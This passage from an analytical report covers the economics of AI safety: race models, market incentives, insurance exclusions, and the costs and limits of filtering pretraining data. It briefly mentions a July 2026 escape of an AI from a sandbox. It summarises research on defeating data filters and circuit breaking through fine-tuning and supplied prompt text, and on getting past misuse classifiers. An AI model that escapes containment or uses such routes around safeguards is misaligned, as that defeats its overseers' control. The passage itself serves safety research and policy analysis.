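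Choi and colleagues give reasons why an early lead might last. Data from users can improve a model, a strong internal model can help build its successor, and customers may find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. This last point complicates Leike's argument, which assumes that customers can leave easily. If switching becomes harder, a developer with a slightly weaker product will lose fewer of its existing customers, but delay will hurt it more because people who sign up with a faster rival will stay there.

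The second assumption is that safety always slows a team down. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be low or even negative and give driverless cars as an example, since few people would buy one that performed well but was unsafe. RLHF is another exception, and part of the cost of a simulated workplace may go toward better performance if the developer also trains agents there. The assumption fits filtering better, since filtering doesn't improve capability.

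The models also treat an accident as a catastrophe for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams receive nothing after a disaster, so customers cannot move to a safer competitor. That assumption may fit a loss of control over a very powerful AI, but not a sandbox escape that embarrasses one company. After an ordinary accident, the careless firm may lose business to its rivals, and in some models competition raises safety for this reason.

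### Later race models

Economists usually expect firms to postpone risky investments that they cannot reverse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this does not hold in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether it or its rival caused it, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares moving first with waiting, and only the fear of being beaten remains.

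In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for the winner. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it had left the market, so it may as well try to win.

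In this model, limiting each firm's resources reduces the risk above the critical number but raises it below that number. A firm's credible promise to be cautious can also help, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

How much rivals would slow down if one laboratory did is uncertain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled three laboratories that each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. When all three race, each spends 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule imposed the same cut on all three, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The laboratory that cuts alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would, and it bears most of the commercial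 cost. Such a developer has a motive to make its safety pledges conditional on what its rivals do.

In Gan's model, under a rule common to all three laboratories, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Cumulative hazard is a running total of risk, on which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing laboratory would wait only for a reduction of at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that amount, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.005 from ignoring the harm to the other two laboratories, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

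These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real industry. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would use 50% of their compute for research, which required a strong contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so it cannot be used to test Leike's claim about switching.

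Racing can also undo part of the benefit of better safety work. When Gan made safety research more productive for all three laboratories, they moved faster, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A cheaper sandbox could have a similar effect if developers used the added protection as a reason to speed up.

Other researchers think firms could restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm moves ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, and when it is high, only pacing is stable.

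Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when the yearly risk from racing exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If profits would grow by 10% a year when both race and by 4% when both pace, the break-even risk is 6% a year. Each firm can watch its rival and respond, so fear of being beaten does not cancel out the danger here, whereas it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Competition is therefore least likely to make firms drop precautions against disasters that would ruin them all. It may still make them drop precautions against smaller accidents, which include most of what a sandbox prevents today.

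Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have more trouble pacing themselves if each can hide its progress until release, since a firm that breaks the arrangement can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals often increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in that model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that sees a close rival can only respond by cutting corners. Firms that interact repeatedly can use the same information to check that the other is keeping to the arrangement.

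Competition can even cause too much delay. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm learns whether its technology is safe by releasing it, and its rival learns from the result. If pre-release tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that probability is high enough, they hold back as they would if they acted together.

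Experts disagree about how hard it would be for developers to coordinate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous participant expected the pressures once seen in the car and chemical industries to be stronger in AI. Another thought a little coordination would be enough, and suggested developers form a jointly owned insurance company to police one another and set minimum standards. Gan's results suggest that such a body would achieve much less if a major developer stayed outside it.

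Few experiments have tested these theories with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

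The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. A later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the baseline case of the fullest analysis.

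The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safely, the player further behind was more likely to choose the unsafe option, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern seemed to reverse. Every participant faced the same kind of competition, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully they would have played without a rival.

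## The view that the market rewards safety spending

A company whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice may lose business or pay a fine, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. People who think the market rewards safety expect many buyers to reason this way. A developer would then earn back some, perhaps all, of its safety spending. Competition could increase that spending, whereas in the race models it reduces safety.

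### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall is the opposite of an alignment tax. In one version, it is work that a company expects to help make very powerful AI safe and to raise the company's own profits within three to twelve months. The period is short because start-ups tend to plan only a month or two ahead.

RLHF is again the usual example. Interpretability tools, which let engineers inspect what happens inside a model, could be another, because they help a company find faults before its customers do. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, divides each research task into small steps that a user can check. Its customers want this checking because their reputations depend on the answers, and it also makes the system easier to supervise.

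Volvo advertised its crumple zones, airbags and side-impact protection for decades and built a valuable brand on them, which offers a precedent for the market rewarding safety spending. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a similar comparison with car crash tests in December 2025, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune (August 2026) used airlines to argue the other side, suggesting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may be adding to distrust of AI by talking so much about its dangers. Both comparisons are plausible. A car buyer can use crash ratings to choose a car, but a business that hears AI described as dangerous may buy less of it.

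A visible mistake can also hurt a developer's reputation and its share price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its AI contained a factual error. But a developer can avoid embarrassing errors like this without trying to be the safest in the industry. Few buyers know enough about AI risks to choose a model for its safety, the way some drivers choose a Volvo.

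Employees may reward safety too. Developers compete hard for researchers, and a researcher with two similar offers may prefer the more careful employer. This matters especially for isolation, because a laboratory's staff, unlike its customers, can see how it runs its experiments.

Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret from rivals. People who make this argument therefore want researchers to look for methods that produce these windfalls and publish them. They also accept that public awareness may be too weak a reward in a crowded market, and that regulation may also be needed.

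### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

These examples don't show how much firms in a market would pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works this out for a simple supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty.

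Both sides can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind the client's model. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that no amount of data could prevent. The second is the avoidable cost of accidents. It starts at *b* and falls as data accumulates, and *β* measures how quickly it falls.

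Suppose *a* is 0.20, *b* is 0.02 and *β* is 0.5. With one unit of data, the cost is 0.22. Four units halve the avoidable part and bring the cost down to 0.21, but halving it again takes sixteen units. Each improvement is smaller and takes more data than the last, so every firm eventually stops adding data.

A client's own data fits its work better than the provider's general data. If a client collects *k* examples and the provider collects *n*ₚ, the client's effective total is *k* + *n*ₚ^*ρ*, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the client's own, but the provider's examples help every client.

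The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much data of its own to add.
4. The clients choose how much to produce, and the total determines their prices.

In the main version, the provider bears no accident costs. It invests in safety only because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

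### Why competing clients invest more

With two clients and the access fee ignored, Tsoy's formula for the first client's profit before it pays for data is

profit = *M* × [(2 − *γ* − 2*c*₁ + *γc*₂) / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*))]²

*M* is the size of the market, *c*₁ is the client's own unit cost and *c*₂ is its rival's. The substitutability *γ* measures how alike the two products are. They hardly compete when *γ* is near 0 and are almost interchangeable when it is near 1.

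If *γ* is 0.5 and both clients have unit costs of 0.22, each earns 0.0973 per unit of market size. If only one client lowers its cost to 0.21, it earns 0.1007, a gain of about 0.0034. If both do, each earns 0.0999, a gain of about 0.0025.

The difference is about 0.0008, the same amount a client loses when its rival improves and it does not. So part of the reward for improving alone is business taken from the rival. The two clients together gain nothing from that transfer, but each counts it when deciding how much to spend.

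For a market of a billion consumers, none of whom would pay more than $1 for a unit, the changes in a client's profit are:

| | Rival improves | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Client improves | +$2.5 million | +$3.4 million |
| Client does not | −$0.8 million | $0 |

Now suppose that the extra safety data costs each client $3 million. A client gains $0.4 million if it alone buys the data. If its rival buys the data, the client loses $0.5 million if it buys too and $0.8 million if it doesn't. Both therefore buy the data, and each ends up $0.5 million worse off than if neither had. As in the earlier example of two firms that both skip a precaution, each client's best choice leaves both worse off, but here that choice is to take the precaution.

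In this example, consumers gain about $3.8 million from the trap because lower costs lead to more output and lower prices. The clients together lose about $1 million, so the market as a whole gains about $2.8 million.

Tsoy proves that, in general, competing clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When *γ* and *β* are both 0.5, his formulas imply that two clients aim for about 21% more effective data than the industry's optimum. The best level for the market as a whole, including consumers, is about 20% above what the two clients aim for. Two clients fall short of the market's optimum at any value of *γ*, but eight or more exceed it when *γ* is 0.5.

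That last result doesn't mean such firms would be too safe, because Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out harm to consumers that no firm pays for. Tougher competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces profits and sales, so each reduction in unit cost is worth less. When products are quite different, making them a little more alike lowers the amount of data each client wants.

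### Why the provider may hold back

The provider pays for its data before it bargains over fees, and then receives only part of what the data is worth. Suppose it could spend $6 million on data that would save each of ten clients $1 million, or $10 million in total. If the provider and each client have equal bargaining power and agree on a fixed subscription, the provider receives $5 million, half of the saving. That is less than the data would cost, so the provider does not buy it.

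The ten clients would be better off paying the provider an extra $2 million between them to collect the data. Because each bargains alone, none has a reason to pay for a benefit that would also go to its competitors. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

When clients also collect their own data, bargaining power is equal, the subscription is fixed and *ρ* is 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Charging per token (a small piece of text that an AI model processes) makes the shortfall worse. It raises the client's cost for each unit it sells, which in Tsoy's model reduces the provider's return on its safety data.

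As long as clients collect data themselves, they make up for what the provider leaves out. The final model is just as safe, but the industry spends more on it because each client gathers data that the provider could have gathered once for all of them. The provider's decision affects the final level of safety only when it collects so much data that clients add none. This tends to happen in markets with many clients, since the provider can charge each of them for the same data.

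### Standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator in this model has several ways to increase safety, and the result depends partly on which firms it targets.

A minimum standard for clients has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter one raises their investment, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which a weak safety rule can backfire. That model has only one client and a different formula for costs.

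A standard for the provider can leave the final product no safer. Suppose clients aim for 100 effective examples and *ρ* is 0.5. If the regulator makes the provider collect 2,500 examples, these count as 50, and clients cut their own collection to 50. The total rises only once the provider has to collect more than 10,000. Below that point, a moderate standard is still useful because it lowers the industry's cost of reaching the same level of safety. In both cases, if the rule is too strict, clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

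Fines for accidents increase *b*, the avoidable cost. When clients collect their own data and *β* is 0.5, doubling *b* raises the amount of effective data they aim for by about 59% and reduces avoidable accidents by about 21%, but lowers their profits. A fine that also covers accidents more data can't prevent raises *a* too, which makes the product less profitable and weakens the reason to invest.

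**Subsidies.** Halving the price of safety data for clients would have the same effect on their investment as doubling *b*, but would raise their profits instead of lowering them. The government would have to pay for the subsidy. If clients collect no data of their own, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Tsoy suggests that a tax on the participants could cover part of the provider's subsidy, which would achieve much of what the ten clients failed to arrange among themselves.

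If the law moves part of an existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's investment changes. Only additional liability changes what firms spend, and here too it helps mainly when safety data can prevent the accidents.

All of these results assume perfect enforcement. A regulator would need audits that measure safety accurately and fines large enough that no firm cheats.

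### Where the model applies

Tsoy restricts the model to frequent, low-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use and become rarer along a smooth curve as data accumulates. A firm can learn such a curve from the complaints it receives, but it cannot learn one for a disaster that has never happened.

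He also assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful. In his account, firms have already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness, the alignment tax is part of *a*, and extra data only brings the model closer to that balance. The refusal training that weakened a model's reasoning in the experiment by Huang and colleagues would violate this assumption, as would any filter that removes knowledge clients want.

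The assumption also explains much of the disagreement with Leike, who worries that customers will leave a developer whose model is less capable or more expensive. In Tsoy's model, a provider cannot win customers by making its product more capable at the expense of safety. He briefly considers a market with several providers and finds that competition lowers their fees without changing how much they invest. He gets this result by treating a rival provider only as an alternative that improves a client's bargaining position, and he has to assume a switching cost to keep several providers in business. He expects that clients relying on an open-weight model will generally have less safety data, because no provider adds any for them.

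The economic model fits containment during research badly. In the model, the provider earns a return on safety only when it lowers a client's costs, and sandboxing a training run doesn't change those costs. A travel agency receives the same chatbot whether the developer trained it on isolated machines or on ones connected to the open internet. The damage from the July 2026 escape was also unrelated to errors in a client's product.

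Customers can notice the other two measures more easily, though this does not always help the developer. An agent that has practised in a simulated workplace may make fewer mistakes in a real one, and a client would pay for that. A client may also notice that a model trained on filtered data knows less about viruses, but will rarely see the misuse that the filter prevented. A developer could make its containment visible by letting outside auditors inspect it and publishing their findings, but this would attract buyers only if they cared about risks that fall mostly on other people.

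Even without paying customers, a developer has some reason to contain its research, since an accident can be expensive for it. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before first selling shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company warns in the filing that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". The risk of that expense gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly in simulation before release. But the developer bears only a share of the loss, which limits how much it will spend, as in the ledger at the start of this report.

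### What buyers appear to pay for

Anthropic is the main commercial example for this view. Dario Amodei told Fortune that safety remains the company's highest-level focus, and the company has presented its models to corporate buyers as less risky than its competitors'. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits this focus with helping the company, then valued at $183 billion, win over large businesses.

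The evidence is suggestive, but businesses may have chosen Claude, Anthropic's model, because it was good at their work rather than because it was safe. Anthropic's leaders also have an obvious interest in saying that safety sells. Stronger evidence would be a price difference between two equally capable models with different safety records, or contracts that pay more for specific precautions.

Dario Amodei has also said that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and that its people "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Fortune, February 2026). If customers fully paid for the safety work, the pressure would ease. Both of his statements can be true if safety attracts some customers but brings in less money than it costs.

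The S-1 contains support for both positions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports warnings that failure to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and financial results, and that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that added safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

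Such warnings are weak evidence of how large either effect is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. A company has good legal reasons to mention even dangers it considers remote.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company and argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, the company expects investors to see such spending as a burden, even though it tells customers that safety is a reason to buy. He also notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards, and attributes the slowdown largely to how its models compared with rivals' in practical use. A reputation for safety doesn't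 seem to have protected the company from that comparison.

### Insurance

Insurers could reward safety more precisely than most customers can. An insurer could charge a business less for accident cover if it uses a safer AI model, much as a fire insurer might offer a discount for sprinklers. So far, insurers have mainly moved towards refusing to cover AI risks.

Verisk, a company whose standard policy wordings most insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions apply to systems that create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One removes generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI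 Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), said she had seen more insurers asking state regulators to let them use the exclusions.

Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that cyber, professional liability and directors' policies may still pay for some losses involving AI. Fenwick, another law firm, observes that some insurers now cover AI explicitly, although exclusions are more common. Darryl Smith, a lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, sees the exclusions as an important step towards helping insurers define, price and manage the risk. On his account, they could lead to insurance that rewards precautions.

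A blanket exclusion offers no discount to a careful business. It can still increase the demand for safety, because a business without cover has to pay for accidents itself. In Tsoy's terms, the exclusion raises *b* for client firms, so they should want more safety data behind the models they use. But the insurer doesn't help them tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, and some may use less AI instead.

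Insurers can most easily price the accidents Tsoy studies, because they soon learn from frequent small claims which precautions work. Severe accidents are much harder to price. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. An insurer that cannot estimate such a loss has no basis for offering a laboratory a lower premium for using a better sandbox.

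## What it costs to filter training data

Filtering training data takes less than 1% of the computing used for training, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI (a research group), AISI and the University of Oxford. Most of the disagreement about filtering is over the useful knowledge it removes along with the dangerous knowledge.

### How the filter works

The researchers wanted a model with little knowledge of how to make biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous facts, they instead filtered out the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge that someone would need before attempting such a weapon. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects and a larger set on general biology.

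The filter works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 15,231 of the papers and picks out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, and after the researchers drop terms that are too common in general biology, 6,178 terms remain on the blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two. This is plain text search, so it needs no AI processors. Of more than 400 million documents in the main training set, about 92% pass.
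3. The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It scores each document in chunks.
4. If any chunk scores above a set threshold, the program deletes the whole document.

The classifier checks the documents that the blocklist flags, because many of them are off-topic. In a test that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist flags, which removes more documents on the target subjects but also more unrelated ones.

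### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage with more science and more instruction-following examples. They tried both versions of the filter in both stages.

| Main stage | Final stage | Target subjects, multiple choice | Target subjects, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
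|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | With classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| With classifier | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

A model that guessed would score 25% on either test of the target subjects. On the test that hid the answer options, filtering lowered the models' scores to about that level. On the multiple-choice test, the best filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That test already excluded nearly a third of the original questions because other models could answer them from the options alone.

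The loss of general knowledge was small. Using the blocklist alone in both stages lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final stage cut the loss to 0.1. Some of these differences are probably noise. One filtered model gained seven points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason why filtering out biology text would help with that.

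These models were also weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, then used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. A model at that level has little expert knowledge to lose, so the results are better evidence of how filtering affects textbook knowledge than of how it affects the help a professional scientist would pay for.

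### Resistance to later training

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP-Bio papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models improved but still performed worse on the target subjects than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects, failed early in the same attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

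This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a few thousand more steps would have added little to the cost. The protection therefore depends on how hard the text is to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect, though a government laboratory could probably do it. *Deep Ignorance* claims resistance to tampering but predicts that enough good data would eventually overcome that resistance.

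The filter failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence the researchers tried worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

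An agent that can search the web can find such text itself. The paper points out that a person could use the same search tool, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little danger. A model that can understand and combine a hundred papers would add more danger.

### Four separate costs

The figure of less than 1% comes from counting arithmetic operations. With the classifier in both stages, building and running the filter took 0.83% as many operations as training. Running it over the data accounted for about 0.25 percentage points, and building it accounted for the rest.

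The compute needed to run a filter depends on how much text it reads, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If a developer trained a model ten times as large on the same text, running the filter would take about 0.025% as many operations as training.

Developers pay for processors by the hour, however, and by that measure filtering was relatively more expensive. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, which is 18% of the 15,600 used to train one model. The processors must have been underused for much of the time, so better engineering should reduce this share. Even at the same efficiency, the share would fall below 1% for models with more than about 130 billion parameters.

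To build a filter, someone has to label examples of the dangerous subject, and each new subject needs its own examples and tests. Checking the filter is expensive because the most direct way to measure its effect is to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were part of a computing contract worth $476,000. A large developer can test its filter on small models for a similar sum, but it has to assume that the results hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

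**Useful knowledge lost to false positives.** A false positive is a harmless document that the filter deletes. The blocklist alone deleted 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version of the filter deleted a blocklisted document only if a classifier rated it more likely than not to be on the target subjects, which removed 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist deleted were harmless.

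O'Brien, who led the filtering work, says that replacing the deleted documents with general biology texts prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. This helps a developer that wants its model to know college-level biology, but is less useful if customers want the specialised virology that was in the deleted papers.

**Retraining when the filter is wrong.** If a filter deletes too much, the developer can train the finished model further on the missing text. If it misses dangerous text, the developer has to suppress what the model learned or retrain from scratch. Starting to filter partway through a run is a poor remedy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

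The last two costs matter most for a large commercial model. A bigger training run makes a mistake more expensive to correct, and a bigger business has more sales to lose. Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on a training run and earns $10 billion a year from the model:

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the filter | Under 1% of the training run | Under $1 million |
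| Lost sales | 0.5% of yearly revenue | $50 million a year |
| Retraining | 5% chance of repeating the run | $5 million |

The lost sales are at least fifty times the cost of the filter. Losing just one dollar of revenue in ten thousand would cost as much as all the filter's computing. Under the adoption test set out earlier, a firm that would lose $1 billion in an accident would need the filter to lower the probability of an accident by about 5.6 percentage points to justify the first year's costs.

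The 0.5% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Benchmarks measure exam scores, and it is unclear how many customers a developer would lose if its model scored a point lower in biology. The developer would also save the cost of serving those customers, so it would lose less than $50 million in profit.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Much of the waste comes from deleting whole documents. A news story about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole story. Rathi and Radford tested a filter that classifies each token separately. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

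The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can mean an infection or a computer security threat. Training then either masks the flagged tokens, so the model can read them but does not learn to predict them, or removes them, so a placeholder hides them completely.

For comparison, Rathi and Radford also built a document filter. It flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. It also let medical text through, because about 77% of all documents contained some. A stricter document filter would catch more of this text but would also remove more harmless material.

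The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The largest models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. In subjects outside biology and medicine, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

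They did slightly worse in biology, so even a precise filter takes something from the neighbouring subject.

#### What customers would notice

A filtered model may make up an answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of the filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A business that sold this model would have to train it to decline such questions or deal with complaints.

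Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that saved money with the simpler document filter could therefore lose customers who never ask about medicine.

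#### Errors and larger models

Labelling every token by hand would be impractical. Rathi and Radford used an interpretability tool to find which internal features of an existing model respond to medical text. They used those features to label a sample of documents, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on the labelled sample. Running this classifier costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs.

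When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, and the largest models can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But the models got worse at everything as the researchers deleted more text.

The trend towards stronger effects may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few that a user supplies. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Some critics argue that a capable model could even work out the missing facts from ordinary physics and chemistry, as people once did. In that case, a filter would work only if it removed that general knowledge as well.

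### The dispute among developers

Anthropic's findings on filtering are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. The filter lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to chance, and the models kept their useful abilities.

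The 33% reduction is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, from 33.7% before filtering to 30.8% after, according to an unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. If guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance, so two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained after filtering. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can remove some dangerous knowledge cheaply, but the cost of removing most of it is still unknown.

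Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. He thought a thorough filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, possibly with "huge costs" for the models' usefulness in science.

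His account is compatible with the experiment. Removing the first third of the dangerous knowledge may take almost no useful knowledge with it, while removing the rest may take a great deal, because the rest overlaps with what scientists use. His account is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering reduced a model's score on one test to chance with little loss of general ability. But that model was small and the test covered facts, whereas Anthropic has to worry about whether a much more capable model could help somebody carry out a project.

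Wei gave no figures, and part of his argument is a prediction. He said that more research could have led to more progress, so the company had not shown that a better filter was impossible. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had measured the loss with textbook questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts. The answer matters because a model can keep its exam scores and still become less useful in a laboratory.

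Wei's other objection was that models increasingly do their own research. Anthropic also tried to filter what models could find that way, but this did not give it enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that check requests and answers while the model is in use, because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

If an agent can look up what it never learned, the developer has to monitor it even when the filter is perfect, and if the monitoring works, the filter adds little. Rathi and Radford reply that a model without the knowledge has to reason about it at length, which gives the monitoring much more to detect. They add that attackers have found cheap ways past existing classifiers. A developer has little reason to pay for a filter if it trusts its classifiers completely, but may want both if it expects them to fail occasionally.

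#### OpenAI's experience

Supporters of filtering have found it hard to reconcile the favourable results with less favourable ones from OpenAI. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI says it filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. This saved it the cost of building new ones.

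Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It remained less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. It might have marginally increased biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models.

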